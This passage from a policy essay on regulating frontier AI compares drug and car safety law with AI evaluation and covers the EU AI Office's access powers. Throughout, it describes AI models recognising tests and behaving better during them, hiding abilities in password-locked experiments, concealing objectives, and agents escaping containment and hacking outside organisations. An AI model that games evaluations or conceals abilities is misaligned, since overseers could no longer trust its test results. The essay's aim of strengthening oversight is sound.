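3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and go through the process again.

The developer also runs lighter tests at chosen points during the model's life, for example when training compute or access reaches a certain level. It must finalise its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and review it at least every 12 months. Under the Code, the developer also estimates when a model will reach the next risk tier, which gives the AI Office some warning.

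The Code is much stricter about the quality of tests than about how much risk it allows. Each developer writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a developer ran excellent tests and then accepted a large risk, the AI Office would find it harder to prove a violation, because Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks but doesn't specify by how much. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

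### Proving safety before release

Under a duty to prove safety, the regulator can withhold permission until the developer supplies better evidence, without having to show that the tests were weak. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such a system could grow out of existing rules on sharing test results. If independent tests did not show that a model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield also suggests that regulators might eventually approve the largest training runs in advance, as they already do with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

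The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, which it often is with frontier models. An uncertain case leads to release if the regulator has to prove danger, and to delay if the developer has to prove safety. Delay may deprive the public of medical or security benefits, and if no available evidence could meet the standard of proof, the law would in effect ban release.

### A general duty to prevent harm

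The House of Commons business committee has called for a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Employers in Britain already have a similar duty under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires them to protect the public from risks their business creates, "so far as is reasonably practicable". They can be convicted even if nobody is injured. In 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over a cooling system that could have spread legionella bacteria, although the prosecution had not shown that anyone had inhaled them. The Act also makes the employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

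Applied to AI, this would let a prosecutor argue that the developer should have run a hundred attempts without refusals because they would have cost little. A general duty also covers dangers that the drafters did not foresee. But a developer may not learn which tests a court considers reasonable until years after release, so a general duty works best as a backstop to a more specific one.

### How drug law sets a standard of proof

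US drug law is an example of requiring companies to prove safety before sale. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company filed evidence that a drug was safe and could normally begin selling it after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object. Congress changed the law in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the US. A company must now wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug and must also provide "substantial evidence" that it works.

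The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The FDA must also refuse a drug if the company has not run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it is safe. This clause covers honest but weak testing, because the FDA can refuse the drug for inadequate tests without having to show that the drug is dangerous.

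The company plans its trials with the FDA. Before giving the drug to people, it must file a plan and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. Early trials, usually with 20 to 80 people, look for side effects and a safe dose. Later trials test whether the drug works, first in up to several hundred patients and then in up to several thousand. Before the largest trials, the company and the FDA usually meet to discuss which patients to include and what result would count as success. The company can ask for a written agreement on the design, which the FDA can later set aside only in narrow circumstances, such as the discovery of a substantial scientific problem. The agreement prevents the company from switching to a more favorable measure after seeing the results and makes it hard for the FDA to raise the standard for success.

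The FDA has traditionally expected two successful trials. If a drug has no effect, a trial at the usual significance level has about a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance that two independent trials both do so is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600. Since 1997, the law has also allowed the FDA to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

After 1962, the FDA reviewed drugs that it had cleared under the old law for safety alone. By 1984 it had dealt with about 3,400 products and found around 1,050 of them ineffective, though companies had sold them for years and many doctors had believed in them. But the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law was the main reason the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and had also occurred in other countries. Although the size of the law's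 effect is disputed, a regime of this kind can plainly delay useful products as well as dangerous ones.

### How car makers certify their own products

American car makers do not need the government's approval before selling a new model. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the government publishes safety standards and each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then buys some cars from dealers and tests them. A failed test can lead to a recall.

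The standards are very exact. One test drives a car into a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour with instrumented dummies in the front seats. It measures the danger to the head with this formula:

> HIC = (length of the interval in seconds) × (average acceleration of the head in g)^2.5

The tester uses the interval of up to 15 milliseconds that gives the highest result, which must not exceed 700. A steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds gives about 418 and passes, while a steady 80 g for the same time gives about 859 and fails. The manufacturer, the regulator and a court can all apply the same formula.

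The 1966 Act requires this precision, since standards must be "stated in objective terms". In 1972, a federal appeals court sent back part of a crash-protection rule after Chrysler and other manufacturers challenged it. The specification for the test dummy was too vague on details such as neck flexibility, so two competent laboratories could have reached different results.

If a car maker ran weak tests, NHTSA could run the official test itself and see whether the car passed, without having to argue about the quality of the maker's tests. Self-certification therefore depends more on having a good test that the regulator can repeat than on trusting the manufacturer. The drawback is that the regulator may take a long time to make rules for dangers outside the published standards. In 1969, NHTSA's predecessor proposed requiring automatic crash protection, but airbags did not become mandatory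 in all new cars until the late 1990s.

### What frontier models lack

Both regimes rely on features that frontier models have only in part:

| Feature | Drugs | Cars | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | A stated condition, dose and group of patients | Driving on public roads | Almost any task a person can do with a computer |
| Stable product | A fixed substance, made by a controlled process | Many vehicles built to one design | Frequent updates, new tools and changing safeguards |
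| Agreed test | A trial planned with the FDA | A published procedure | Competing methods, and no settled test for loss of control |
| Measurable harm | Patients' health during and after treatment | Forces on a dummy, linked to research on injuries | Rare and severe events, many of which have never happened |

The contrast has exceptions, since doctors often prescribe drugs for conditions that the FDA never considered, and car makers now update software after sale. A law can make up for some of what is missing by defining the harms that a developer must rule out, rather than defining the model's uses, and by requiring a new evaluation after a material change. For tests of hacking ability, evaluators could agree on practice networks, computing budgets and scoring rules.

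Measuring rare harms is much harder. Evaluators cannot stage a biological attack as an experiment, and waiting for a real one would defeat the purpose of testing. Aviation has faced a similar problem. Under US guidance for large passenger aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. A manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate at 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight in a single aircraft. Engineers therefore combine tests with an analysis of how parts fail and whether backups would work. An AI safety case can follow the same structure, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

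### How good the evidence is now

Current testing methods can support some claims about a model but are far too weak for others. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can establish that a model has a capability and can support bounded claims about bias or robustness. These tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as one that has none.

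Passing a set of tests may be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective at 10 per cent. If such a model would pass every test, a pass leaves the chance at 10 per cent. If the tests would catch it three times in ten and never raise a false alarm, a pass lowers the chance to about 7 per cent (0.07 / 0.97). More tests of the same kind add little evidence if the model can recognise them all.

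Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 legal and policy instruments, including SB 53 and the EU Act, and concluded that the evidence these instruments accept often assumes more access than independent evaluators have. The paper's title somewhat overstates the legal demand, since SB 53 requires developers to describe and summarise their risk assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. But the problem is still serious for anyone drafting a stricter law. If the statute demands proof of something that tests cannot prove, developers will submit the tests anyway and regulators will be under pressure to accept them.

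Examining a model's internal activity may help. In experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite, simple detectors trained on this activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. But if only one response in a thousand were deceptive, more than nine in ten flagged responses would be honest. The detectors could guide an investigation, but a single flag would be weak evidence of deception. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are too immature to close the gap on their own.

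#### Models that recognise tests

Models can sometimes detect that they are in a test, perhaps because the files look too tidy or the opportunity to misbehave is too obvious. They may then behave better than they would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models may have stronger hidden capabilities.

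Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official emissions test because their software recognised it and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions during normal driving. AI evaluators can likewise use realistic tasks and compare test results with monitored everyday use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but an AI model can learn during training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it.

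#### METR's review of Anthropic's report

In August 2026, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the company's internal version of the argument for this conclusion on behalf of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

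They gave more weight to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

This was a fairly light review of a written report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. The review is still troubling evidence for a regulator. An argument that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, so a developer cannot simply reuse it.

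Other evidence is also becoming less useful. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company's best task-based evaluations of automated AI research had become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous use. Good test results don't ensure that a safeguard keeps working.

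### A standard that fits the evidence

A drafter can borrow from drug law without borrowing its clinical trials. The central duty might read:

> The developer must show that the model and its safeguards do not create an unacceptable risk of severe harm, with evidence from which qualified independent experts could fairly reach the same conclusion. The developer must use all reasonably applicable evaluation methods.

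The developer in the example would fail this standard because it left out methods that were cheap and readily available. The clause does not name any test, so it can apply to methods not yet invented. It also allows different kinds of evidence. A developer could argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. But good behaviour in tests would not be enough on its own to show that a capable model has no hidden objectives.

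Applying this burden to every covered model would be excessive. For most models, developers could have an EU-style duty to evaluate and mitigate risks, without needing prior approval. A developer would have to prove its case before release or extensive internal use only if the model scored above a set level on the screening test. If the model scored close to that level, the developer would have to prove its case only before releasing the weights.

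Developers of the most capable models may be unable to meet the standard. The law would then delay those models until evaluation science or the safeguards improved. Legislators who think this goes too far could accept weaker evidence for a limited release to vetted users, but they should do so openly instead of treating a poor test as proof.

### Whether a law would entrench poor tests

The most persuasive objection to mandatory testing is that the science is too young. *Trust but Verify* notes that premature rules may lock in ineffective policies, while delay leaves the public exposed to serious risks. Once a test has legal force, developers train staff and build systems around it, and may train models to do well on it. Regulators may then be reluctant to admit that the test no longer measures what it should.

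Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks outside researchers should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. That work could lead to shared technical standards.

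A statute that named today's tests would have this problem. If Congress had required the evaluations of automated research that Anthropic was using early in 2026, those tests would have been nearly useless by August. The clause above avoids this by specifying only the outcome. It would also help produce the evidence Cotra wants if the rules required developers to publish their methods and results, except where this would help an attacker.

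Moving the detail into secondary rules does not fully solve the problem, because officials can also let a code go out of date. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting called for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases. Two years is too long to keep an evaluation method without checking it. A better rule would make each approved method expire after 12 months unless the regulator renewed it. The general standard would still apply after a method expired. Developers should also be free to use another method if they can show that it works at least as well, as the Code already encourages.

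A flexible standard, however, can leave developers unsure which tests to prepare for, and a regulator could use it to make new demands late in the process. The FDA's written agreements on trial design offer a partial solution. Under a similar arrangement, a developer could submit its evaluation plan before testing and get a decision within a few weeks. The regulator could reopen an agreed plan only for a stated reason, such as a newly discovered capability or evidence that models can distinguish the test from ordinary use.

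### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Evaluations can help estimate a risk, but they cannot determine whether society should accept it. SB 53 and the Code of Practice both leave that judgement largely to developers. Developers know their models best and can adjust quickly as they learn more, but they also earn money from releasing them, while other people bear much of the risk.

Anthropic's experience shows how much can depend on thresholds that a developer sets for itself. Its August report announced updated thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. Both changes may have had good reasons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning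 threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide when it had met the threshold.

The legislature should at least define the harm and say who decides what probability of it is tolerable. SB 53 defines the harm but gives no tolerable probability. Britain's Health and Safety Executive did propose a number in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It proposed that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if the accident's estimated frequency was more than one in 5,000 a year.

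Nobody can currently estimate the risk from a frontier model precisely. A number would still be useful, because developers and regulators would then have to argue about the same question. It would also draw attention to the total risk, which a regulator could miss by looking at each model separately. If 20 models each carried an independent risk of one in 5,000 a year, the combined risk would be about one in 250 a year.

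The regulator will have to turn the general limit into capability thresholds. For example, it might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards once the model can break into a well-defended practice network without human help. Developers and outside experts should be able to propose and challenge thresholds, but a public body that answers to the legislature should make the final decision.

### What goes in the statute and what stays outside it

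A drafter can sort the provisions by how often they will need to change and how much political authority they need:

| Instrument | What it should contain | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The harms covered, the duty, the burden and standard of proof, and limits on the regulator's discretion | The legislature |
| Regulations | Risk limits, capability thresholds, screening scores and deadlines | A minister or regulator, after consultation and subject to legislative oversight |
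| Code of practice | How to plan an evaluation, draw out a model's abilities, test safeguards and write a safety case | The regulator, working with outside experts |
| Technical standards | Test environments, file formats, scoring methods and the reporting of uncertainty | Standards bodies, with the regulator's approval |

Risk limits involve judgements about how much danger the public should accept, so a technical committee should not set them in a standard. But a precise number in the statute could be hard to correct if it proved badly wrong. Regulations are a reasonable compromise if the statute requires the regulator to set the limits by a fixed date and the legislature can reject them.

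The EU expects technical standards to take over part of the Code's role. Under Article 55, developers may rely on the Code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, and a developer that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Companies usually have more staff to send to standards committees than universities or charities do, so they may heavily influence the result. A statute should therefore let the regulator reject all or part of a standard, and withdraw its approval as soon as evaluators find that unsafe models can pass the tests.

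## Giving the regulator access to models and records

To apply a standard of proof, someone outside the company has to examine the model and the records behind the developer's claims. Developers still mostly choose who does this. In 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed the company to working with embedded outside evaluators. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but argues that a developer's good faith should not substitute for a regulator.

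A legal right of access would end that dependence. But "access" can mean anything from a customer account to a copy of the model, and if the law doesn't define it, developers may offer only the account.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What the evaluator gets | Safety questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The model as customers use it, with refusals and filters | How hard is it for a determined user to get dangerous help? |
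| Version without refusals | The same model without its training to decline requests | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
| Reasoning traces | The text a model writes while working towards an answer | Did the model fail, hold back or notice the test? |
| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further | Is it hiding an ability? How cheaply could someone remove its safeguards? |
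| Weights | The trained parameters, or the means to run experiments on them | What happens inside the model when it deceives? Is the released model the one the evaluator tested? |
| Training records | Data, compute logs, earlier versions and all test results | Does the law cover the model? Did it train on the test questions? Did the developer leave out bad results? |
| Staff interviews | Conversations with the people who built and tested the model | Why did they choose these tests, and what worried them? |

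The public interface is a poor way to measure a model's ability, because testers can't tell whether the model could have done the tasks it refuses. Suppose a model is given 100 hacking tasks, completes 30, fails 20 and refuses 50. Its true success rate could be anything from 30 to 80 per cent. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-6 Astra and counted refusals as successes, as Martino Lena describes. This is cautious, but it makes the score depend partly on how often the model refuses. Giving the regulator access to a version without refusals removes most of the uncertainty.

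Reasoning traces are useful only while they reflect how the model reaches its answers. OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. A right to read traces may therefore become less useful over time, and a statute should not depend on it.

Fine-tuning a model can reveal abilities that questions cannot. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the full ability. The researchers planted this behaviour themselves, so a model that learned to hide an ability in some other way might be harder to expose. Even so, an evaluator who can only ask questions has little chance of finding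 a hidden ability.

Records are the easiest kind of access to provide and probably the most neglected. For example, a developer might run a test under five different settings and publish only the lowest score, and the regulator could find the other four only in the developer's logs. Martino Lena proposes a public list, owned by the regulator, of the points in a model's life at which developers make judgement calls, such as when to stop testing. Developers would have to explain their decision at each point but could decide as they liked. This requirement is too weak to serve as a safety standard, but the regulator could use the list to work out which records to ask for.

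### The EU procedure step by step

The EU has the most detailed access rules in force. They come from Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act and from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The AI Office acts for the Commission and can go through the following steps:

1. **Structured dialogue.** The AI Office may first talk to the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. This step is optional.
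2. **Information request.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
3. **Decision to evaluate.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states.
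4. **Access decision.** The Commission specifies the technical means, components and conditions of access, and the time limit.
5. **Appointment of experts.** The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation for it.
6. **Preliminary findings.** If the Commission is considering a fine, it must send the developer its findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages.

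Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model on two grounds: to check compliance if the documents it obtained under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The second ground does not require the AI Office to find the documents insufficient first, which matters in an emergency. It applies particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of outside experts who advise the AI Office. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

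#### What the Commission can ask for

The European Commission's Regulation allows evaluators surprisingly broad access. This may include the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. It may extend to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, which should rule out providing a version of the model that refuses most of the test.

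The Commission can also set minimum speeds. Without them, a developer could spoil a week of testing with a slow connection without formally refusing anything. An AI agent may take thousands of steps to complete a task. At 2 seconds per step, 5,000 steps take under three hours; at 30 seconds, they take almost 42 hours.

The Commission sets the deadline for providing access in each decision, and the developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. This flexibility makes sense because opening a customer account takes minutes, while arranging secure access to weights may take weeks. A statute could still set default limits, such as two working days for the public interface and ten for the weights, so that requests don't have to begin with a negotiation.

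Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with developers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. It can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through public procurement. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

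#### Confidentiality and refusal

Experts must keep the developer's secrets, and the Commission has to assess their security arrangements before appointing them. If the case moves towards a fine, the developer can see the Commission's file, but only after receiving the preliminary findings. Unredacted documents go to a small number of named outside lawyers and technical experts. A company that calls something a business secret may have to justify the claim document by document. If it fails to, the Commission can treat the information as non-confidential.

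These rights of defence are necessary, but they may expose the Commission's tests. The developer is entitled to the documents that the preliminary findings mention, subject to redactions. Evaluators should therefore keep unused tasks in reserve, as they may have to reveal part of a test to defend its result.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company ignores a first information request, the Commission can send a second, and the company faces a fine if it fails to answer that one.

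#### What the EU rules leave out

Articles 91 and 92 do not let the Commission inspect a developer's offices or question its staff on the spot, though it has these powers over large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. The omission is serious because what a developer chose not to write down can matter as much as its documents. Hungary has proposed going further than inspections by placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories.

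The Act's exemption for research may also limit access. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue the exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's authority. On that reading, the AI Office could not demand access to an unreleased model even after the model had broken out of a test and attacked another company. A new law should state that the right of access begins when the duty to test does, including for internal deployment.

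### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its Article 91 powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests.

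The Commission has not published the letters, so their content is known mainly through Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Many of the questions concerned copyright. On safety, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. In October, she added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

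Virkkunen later said that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026)). According to Constantin's summary of reporting by Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. This supports making access compulsory, since voluntary cooperation did not give the regulator what it needed.

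Information requests are only a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as investigating both companies over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on whether models are becoming harder to monitor (European Commission's *AI scientific panel*).

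In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter from three civil society groups, who want the Commission to proceed to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.

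The letter is right that declarations are weak. By late November, four months after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, the only steps the Commission had made public were requests for information. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the Commission's powers began only in August and a regulator's first case has to survive in court. But a developer can release a new model in four months, and written answers about the old one may then be of little use. A good statute would let the regulator test a model while it waits for written answers.

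### How Volkswagen's cars passed their tests

A regulator can test a product in its own laboratory and still not learn how it behaves in use. In the official US emissions test, a driver runs the car on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds without moving the steering wheel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found in 2015 that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used the steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise the test and turn the pollution controls fully on.

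Researchers at West Virginia University had found the gap between laboratory and road emissions while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment or the roads were unlikely to have caused the Volkswagens' high readings. The same two Volkswagens passed when tested in the laboratory of California's air regulator.

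The university published these results in 2014, but regulators waited more than a year for the true explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled nearly 500,000 cars to update their software. California tested the updated cars and found that their road emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted what its software did in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges that included obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents.

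The EU used to rely heavily on approving car models before sale, and national authorities did little testing of cars already on the road. Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, requires them to test vehicles on the market. Each country must run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there the previous year, with a minimum of five, and at least a fifth of the tests must cover emissions. A country with 2.8 million new registrations must therefore run 70 tests, 14 of them on emissions. The Commission can also test vehicles itself, including when a national authority is reluctant to embarrass a local manufacturer.

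The AI Act sets no minimum number of evaluations. Article 92 says that the AI Office "may" evaluate a model, so it could go years without testing one. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, so any minimum would have to be modest. One unannounced test a year of each developer's most widely used model would be a start.

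### Rules for products that can recognise a test

#### Unannounced tests

An AI regulator should be able to buy access through ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer, and compare the results with those of the official evaluation. Suppose the model refused 190 of 200 dangerous requests (95 per cent) in the official test, but only 170 of 200 similar requests (85 per cent) from the ordinary accounts. That difference of 10 percentage points is more than three times its standard error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

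The law would have to override terms of service that forbid such requests or require customers to identify themselves. It would also need to account for developers who may report the regulator's account to the police as a suspected attacker. A confidential register of test accounts, open to the police but not to developers, would probably prevent most of these mistakes.

Unannounced tests are good at catching a developer that gives evaluators a specially prepared model. They help less if the model itself recognises artificial tasks, since it can do that whichever account the tester uses. To address that problem, the regulator needs access to the developer's monitoring data from everyday use.

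#### Tests of the deployed version

Evaluators also need to know that the model they tested is the one customers get. One method is to compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The regulator records the hash during the evaluation and later checks it on the developer's servers. Developers often run compressed copies of a model to save money, so they would have to register each copy and show that it behaves like the original. The record should also include any filters and the standing instructions that the model receives, because a developer can weaken a safeguard by changing these without altering the weights.

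#### An offence of misleading an evaluator

The EU can fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. That covers false documents well, but it fits less neatly when a developer answers every question truthfully and supplies a model that it has quietly prepared for the test. A separate offence might read:

> A person commits an offence if they intentionally or recklessly mislead the evaluator, knowing that an evaluation is taking place or is likely. Misleading the evaluator includes supplying a version of a model that differs materially from the one they have described, causing a model to behave differently when evaluated, and destroying or withholding relevant records.

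The law should limit what counts as "causing". A developer should not be guilty of an offence because its model learned to recognise tests and behaved differently during them without the developer's knowledge. But once the developer has evidence of this, it should have to tell the regulator promptly, and hiding the evidence should count as misleading the evaluator. Evaluators also sometimes want a special version of the model, such as one without refusals, and a developer that supplies it openly is not misleading anyone.

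### Access without publication

Access is different from transparency because an evaluator can see evidence that the public cannot. For example, Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November 2026 assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

This concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to every competitor, and a safety law should not help to spread it. But the company with the most to gain from secrecy also decided what to redact.

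METR concluded in a separate review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this from the report alone, so giving one competent evaluator access was useful even though the public saw little of the evidence. It would have been more useful if a regulator had been entitled to see the full assessment.

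A statute can give the regulator every evaluation report unredacted and still allow redactions in the public version. The developer could propose these redactions, but the regulator would decide whether to accept them, under a rule like the EU's that a company must justify each claim of secrecy. Each redaction should carry a short description of what is missing, for example "results of an internal experiment on research speed". It should also have an expiry date, because information that would help a rival today may be harmless in 18 months, except for information such as instructions for making a weapon, which should stay secret indefinitely.

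Developers may reply that they would never have given METR access on these terms. That may well be true, and a law should leave room for voluntary projects on terms set by the company and the evaluator. But a developer should not be able to substitute a voluntary review for the mandatory one.

### Trade secrets and the security of weights

Developers object to mandatory access mainly because it creates more ways for their secrets to leak. Training methods and data are among their most valuable assets, and an official who has seen them might later work for a competitor. Drug regulators have long had a duty to keep manufacturing secrets confidential. An AI law can impose the same duty and add criminal penalties for leaks and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor.

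Legal duties do not protect a regulator's records from hackers. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders had obtained documents about the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. Some later appeared online, including some that the attackers had altered. A regulator should therefore hold as little as possible and normally examine secret records on the developer's systems instead of collecting copies.

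The same reasoning applies even more strongly to weights, since anyone who steals them has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. Evaluators rarely need to copy them elsewhere. The EU rules allow access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure, so the Commission can run its experiments where the model is hosted. Limiting outgoing data makes theft much harder. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies about 1,000 gigabytes, while 20,000 test transcripts of 100 kilobytes each total 2 gigabytes. With a limit of 5 gigabytes a day, an evaluator could export all the transcripts within a day, but a thief would need 200 days to copy the weights.

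Testing on the developer's systems may let the developer watch, learn the test questions, and train its next model on them. This is why the European Commission can require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access. But security teams also use logs to detect theft. The best compromise is probably to record who connected, when, and how much data left the system, but not the questions or the answers. An independent custodian could keep the full record in case of a later dispute about what the evaluator did.

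A version of the model without refusals is also dangerous because it will readily help an evaluator who has bad intentions. Only named, vetted people working in a contained environment should have access to it. The regulator's containment must meet the same standard as the developer's, since an agent that escapes from a government test can do just as much damage.

Developers also worry that a regulator will demand everything in the hope of finding something. To prevent this, Article 92 requires the Commission to state the purpose and reasons for each request, and the Regulation also requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. These are good limits, but the law should not require the regulator to always try the least intrusive access first, because that would give a developer months of warning before anyone looked at the weights.

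### Protecting outside researchers

The West Virginia team could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission, because anyone can hire a car and measure its exhaust. Researchers who test a closed AI model work on the developer's servers, under the developer's terms, and the developer can close their accounts. Those terms commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what a safeguard test involves. Researchers may also worry about prosecution for computer misuse. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but the department can change that policy, and companies can still sue.

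Regulators have misjudged this kind of research before. In July 2015, two months before the Volkswagen scandal broke, the EPA opposed copyright exemptions that would have made it easier for owners and researchers to examine vehicle software. It feared that people would use the exemptions to tamper with their cars' emission controls. The fear was sensible, but Volkswagen had already installed the most harmful software in the cars itself.

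*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The EU's Code of Practice contains a similar commitment not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. Both commitments are voluntary, and researchers whose findings embarrass a company are the most likely to need stronger protection.

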